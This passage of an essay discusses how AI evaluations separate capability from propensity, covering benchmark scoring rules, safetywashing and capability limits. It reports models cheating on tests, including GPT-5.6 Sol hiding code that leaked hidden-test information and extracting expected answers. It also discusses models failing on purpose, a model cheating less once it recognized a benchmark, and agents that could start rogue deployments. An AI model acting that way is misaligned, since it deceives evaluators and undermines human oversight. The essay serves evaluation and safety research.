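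chance of harm = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose model A tries to break into a company's servers in 1 of every 1,000 runs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Model B tries in 1 of every 10 runs but succeeds in only 0.9% of its attempts. Each breaks in about 9 times in 10,000 runs, so a safety score that counted break-ins would rate them equal. But if the next version of each model tries as often as before and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, A's break-in rate will stay the same and B's will rise a hundredfold.

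The two models also need different precautions, because B is fairly safe only until it becomes more capable, and A only until someone retrains it. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that a little retraining might be enough to make A unsafe.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an idea that philosophers have applied to people since the early twentieth century. Roughly, a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it tried.

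They explain the details with an imaginary man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability. And if he sorts a hundred vases correctly because he has seen them all before with their labels on, he has shown that he can recognize those vases, not that he can detect forgeries. The same problem arises with language models when their training text contains the answers to a test.

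What counts as trying is less clear for a language model. Harding and Sharadin avoid assuming that models have intentions. They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that the model was aiming at that task. They suggest testing this by checking whether the output changes when we change something that matters to the task, and stays the same when we change something that doesn't.

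Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should give a different answer for 24 + 34 and the same answer for "23 plus 34". But if the user had told it to say 57 whatever the question was, it would still say 57 when we changed 23 to 24, and we should conclude that it was repeating a number that happened to be correct. A model can also try to add and get the sum wrong.

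Harding and Sharadin recommend testing a model for an ability under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts, and discarding every output that isn't an attempt. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds when it tries under at least one set of conditions. To compare two models fairly, we should test each under the conditions in which it does best, even if those differ. This would favour testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that helped it most.

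This analysis helps explain what safety training does. Developers often train a model on people's preferences between pairs of its answers, and afterwards it may refuse nearly every request for hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think that such training usually leaves the model able to write it but less likely to try, partly because a little further training reverses the effect. By contrast, prompting a model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed but doesn't affect whether it tries.

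When a filter blocks every harmful answer, the model behind it can still write hate speech, although the product that customers use can't. A regulator might care only about the product, but anyone worried about thieves copying the model should care about what it can do without the filter.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis has trouble with a model that never tries. If safety training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most of us would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest that we could also require the model to have some practical way of getting started. For safety purposes, it seems more useful to ask how much retraining would bring the behaviour back, which they mention as a possible measure of how hard an ability is to draw out.

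### Deciding what counts as trying and as success

In the hospital example, the poisoner's low score didn't reflect her medical knowledge. Harding and Sharadin's method gives a better result because the tester discards her murders, which weren't attempts to cure anyone, and judges her only on the patients she tried to save. But if she never tried to save anyone, the tester has nothing to judge. Harding and Sharadin say we should be cautious in judging a model's ability if it attempts only a narrow range of the tasks.

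The tester also had to decide that she wasn't trying. To measure what an agent can do, we need some idea of what it was aiming at during the test, and Taylor's umbrella example shows that different aims can produce the same behaviour. We also need to know what an agent can do before we can measure its restraint, because a model that is too weak to break into a bank shows no restraint by staying out.

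What counts as success also depends on the tester. Addition has only one sensible standard, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can write a persuasive letter has to decide whom the letter should persuade, and of what. This is the familiar problem of construct validity, and it can let values into the measurement.

None of this makes good goals part of capability. The tester sets the standard of success and attributes to the model a local aim, such as finding a sum. A paperclip maximizer and a devoted nurse will both try to add correctly when they need the right total.

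### One model, four scores

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 programming tasks. It solves 60 of them in the way the tester intended, passes 20 by cheating, refuses 10 and fails 10. The tester could report any of these scores:

| Cheating | Refusals | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 80 of 100 = 80% | How often does the model's work pass the checks? |
| Failure | Failure | 60 of 100 = 60% | How often does someone who sets a task get a proper solution? |
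| Failure | Left out | 60 of 90 = 67% | How often does the model solve a task properly if it doesn't refuse? |
| Left out | Left out | 60 of 70 = 86% | How often does it succeed when it tries to solve a task properly? |

The 60% figure is relevant to a customer who wants working software, because refusals and fake solutions are both useless to her. The 80% figure is relevant to someone who worries that models can get past automatic checks, since fooling a checker takes skill. The 67% figure is useful to a developer considering training the model to refuse less often, as long as the refused tasks are about as hard as the others.

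The 86% comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's idea of a capability, but it may be too high. Models may well cheat most on the tasks that are too hard for them, and leaving those tasks out raises the success rate. The model's real rate is 60% if it couldn't have solved any of the 30 tasks it refused or cheated on, and 90% if it could have solved all of them. The results alone don't show where in that range the real rate falls.

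The tester could find out by rerunning the 30 tasks with the loopholes closed and with a prompt that the model is less likely to refuse. If the model then solved 5 of the tasks it had cheated on and 8 of those it had refused, it would have shown that it can solve 73 of the 100.

The same results are also evidence of the model's propensities. It refused 10% of the tasks and cheated on 20%. But if only 40% of the tasks had a loophole, it cheated on half of the tasks where cheating was possible. A model that cheats whenever it can will look fairly honest on a test where few tasks have loopholes.

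### How METR scores cheating

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, met this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In its intermediate submissions on one task, it hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

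| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

So the rule for scoring cheating changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research.

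Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable default, because a model shouldn't get credit for an ability it hasn't shown. But it isn't the cautious choice for judging whether a model is dangerous. If a model cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, the standard method underestimates its ability, and someone who relied on the result might give the model too much freedom.

METR thinks that how much a model cheats also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Gray Swan's results therefore describe how models behave in its scenarios, rather than a fixed property of the models.

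### Safetywashing

Developers can also make the opposite mistake of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen by checking whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything besides general capability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They then calculated the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most, much as psychologists do to find g. This combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test scores, and they used it to measure capability. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

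For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In every row of the table, a higher benchmark score means safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
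| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

A developer who trained a larger model in 2024 could therefore expect a better score on ETHICS without working on the model's ethics. Ren and colleagues point out that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities. This is Dung's distinction between moral reasoning and moral motivation, and the results fit it well. But Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

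The paper describes the correlations for the two propensity tests as low, which is misleading. One of them is −66.8%, about as strong as the usual correlation between two capability tests, but in the opposite direction. On that test, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This counts against the hope that capability brings good conduct, but it doesn't show that capability and conduct are unrelated.

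Later studies found weaker relationships. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, was much less inclined to misbehave than most of the models that ranked above it in ability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much such results depend on which models researchers include. Among its original 21 models, the correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment had a magnitude of 0.45. Adding 19 newer models reduced it to 0.16. Models with similar ability differed in safety depending on who made them, and within a single company the relationship was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. One test of resistance to harmful requests had also become too easy. Eleven of the 22 models refused every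 request, so the test could not detect any remaining differences among those 11.

These changes show a weakness in using correlation to decide what a benchmark measures. If every developer put more effort into honesty training for its largest models, scores on even a good test of honesty would correlate strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues also propose defining AI safety research by goals that are "empirically separable" from general progress in capabilities. This is a useful guide to where extra work is most needed, but an odd definition. If models became more honest as they became more capable, honesty would stop counting as a safety goal, although it would matter as much as before.

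### Truthfulness and following instructions

Capabilities researchers and safety researchers both count some of the same traits, such as truthfulness, as part of their field. Ren and colleagues explain that a statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A model that gives the wrong date for a treaty because it never learned the right one has said something false without being dishonest.

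Suppose we ask a model 200 questions in a neutral way and it answers 150 correctly. We then ask them again, making clear which false answer we would like to hear, and it switches to the false answer on 30 of the 150. It is dishonest on 20% of the questions it can answer, and truthful on 120 of the 200, or 60%. A later version answers 190 correctly when asked neutrally, and switches to the false answer on 38 of them. Its developer could announce a large improvement in truthfulness, because it is now truthful on 152 questions, or 76%, even though it is still dishonest on 20% of the questions it can answer.

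The same thing happens with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose two weather forecasters work in a town where it rains on half of all days. One says every day that the chance of rain is 50%. The other says 90% on half of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure, is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second. It averages the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The difference comes entirely from the second forecaster knowing more about the weather.

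Ren and colleagues found this pattern in language models. The Brier score's ranking had a correlation of 95.5% with the ranking by accuracy, while the correlation with accuracy was 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, since the model's knowledge will be much the same in both cases.

Following instructions is harder to classify. Domingues and colleagues counted it as an ability, but other researchers use MT-Bench, which partly tests the same thing, as a measure of alignment. Both classifications are defensible, because a model must both understand what someone wants and be disposed to do it.

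Researchers could separate capability from alignment by giving a model pairs of equally difficult instructions, only one of which conflicts with its tendencies. If a model that tends to write long answers can keep to exactly 300 words but not to exactly 30, even though both limits are equally easy to check, a lack of understanding is probably not why it misses the shorter limit.

### Unwilling models and models that recognize tests

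A refusal is visible, but a model could also fail on purpose, and its result would then look the same as that of a model that had done its best. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. A model that solves a hard problem it hasn't seen before can solve problems of that kind, but a model that fails may be either unable or unwilling. In the example of the 100 tasks, the model might have been able to do even the 10 it plainly failed, which would raise the upper limit from 90% to 100%.

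Testers can reduce this doubt but not remove it. They can vary the conditions, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, give the model some extra training on the task, or check whether its result is consistent with how it does on similar tasks. For example, a model that does advanced mathematics but fails at long division should be tested further.

A different problem arises when a model recognizes that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. During testing, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. This is a reason to doubt that a model's conduct in a test is a good guide to its conduct elsewhere, although it doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently as a result. The doubt is stronger because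 peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less after learning that it was in a benchmark.

Awareness of being tested matters more when measuring propensity than when measuring capability. A candidate who knows she is being examined can easily behave well, but she can't pretend to know Latin. She could pretend not to know it, though, so tests of ability avoid this problem only if the candidate wants to do well.

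It also makes good results harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a company that notices cheating would probably notice worse behavior too. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

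This worry is fair, but if bad conduct is reassuring and good conduct is suspicious, no behavioural test result can count in a model's favour. Evaluators therefore need other evidence to decide which explanation is right, such as how the developer trained the model and whether the training rewarded it for hiding anything.

### Using a capability measure as a limit

How to measure capability is also becoming a political question. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models, with each company promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and supported the idea of shared measures.

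The proposal assumes that more capable models won't automatically be better behaved. If they were, there would be no reason to hold capability back until oversight caught up.

Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text in its first stage of training. Loss seems appealingly neutral because nobody has to decide how much mathematics matters compared with persuasion. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect the skills models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

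The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, show how much this can matter. The index in the table measures overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. oaoage also reports that companies could change a model's loss by adjusting how they train or test it, and that a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

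An index of abilities avoids the problem with reinforcement learning, but it brings back the choices about which tasks to include and how to weight them. The results also depend on the scoring rules. Under a limit on models with a time horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and far above it if cheating counted as success. Companies would then be arguing about a scoring rule, and a great deal of money might depend on it.

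Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic now favours using several measures together, which according to oaoage would cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are about what models can do or are doing for research, so a company would still need separate evidence about what its models are inclined to do.

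### Reporting the two separately

Some organizations already report ability and inclination separately. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both "the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The distinction helps because a company could try to change this finding by reducing either one.

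Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* likewise separates how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If a company combined these into one score, progress in research could hide a decline in oversight.

The simplest improvement would be for testers to publish the counts behind a score. For the 100 programming tasks, they could report 60 proper solutions, 20 cases of cheating, 10 refusals and 10 failures, and note that 40 of the tasks had a loophole. Readers could then calculate whichever percentage they need and check whether a result holds under different values, as Alexandrova advises.

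Testers should also report the test conditions, including the prompts, the harness and any extra training, and how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often a model tries to do something as well as whether it can, since users care about what it will do in practice. For safety benchmarks, Ren and colleagues ask developers to publish how strongly scores correlate with general capability. This is useful to know, but a low correlation doesn't prove that the benchmark is good.

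### Whether full separation is possible

A critic could object that no reporting practice will completely separate capability from alignment. Testers have to judge what a model was trying to do before they can measure its ability, and they can't interpret its restraint without knowing what it was able to do. Recognizing a test also takes ability, so as a model becomes more capable, its behavior in tests may reveal less about its propensities.

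The same difficulty arises in classifying research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, which requires a rule about which work counts. They say the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. For instance, teaching a model to follow instructions more exactly may make it both safer and more useful.

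The critic is right that complete separation is impossible in practice. Doctors have a similar problem when they measure grip strength, because the test is only accurate if the patient squeezes as hard as she can. Strength and willingness are still different things, and a strong patient may be uncooperative. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require perfect measurements either, since an agent can have a goal that no test reveals.

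Testers can also choose which kind of error to risk. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than overlook work that speeds up AI. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release could assume that it can do all 30 of the tasks it refused or cheated on, and put its ability at 90%. A customer who only wants working software should assume that the model will properly solve 60 tasks.
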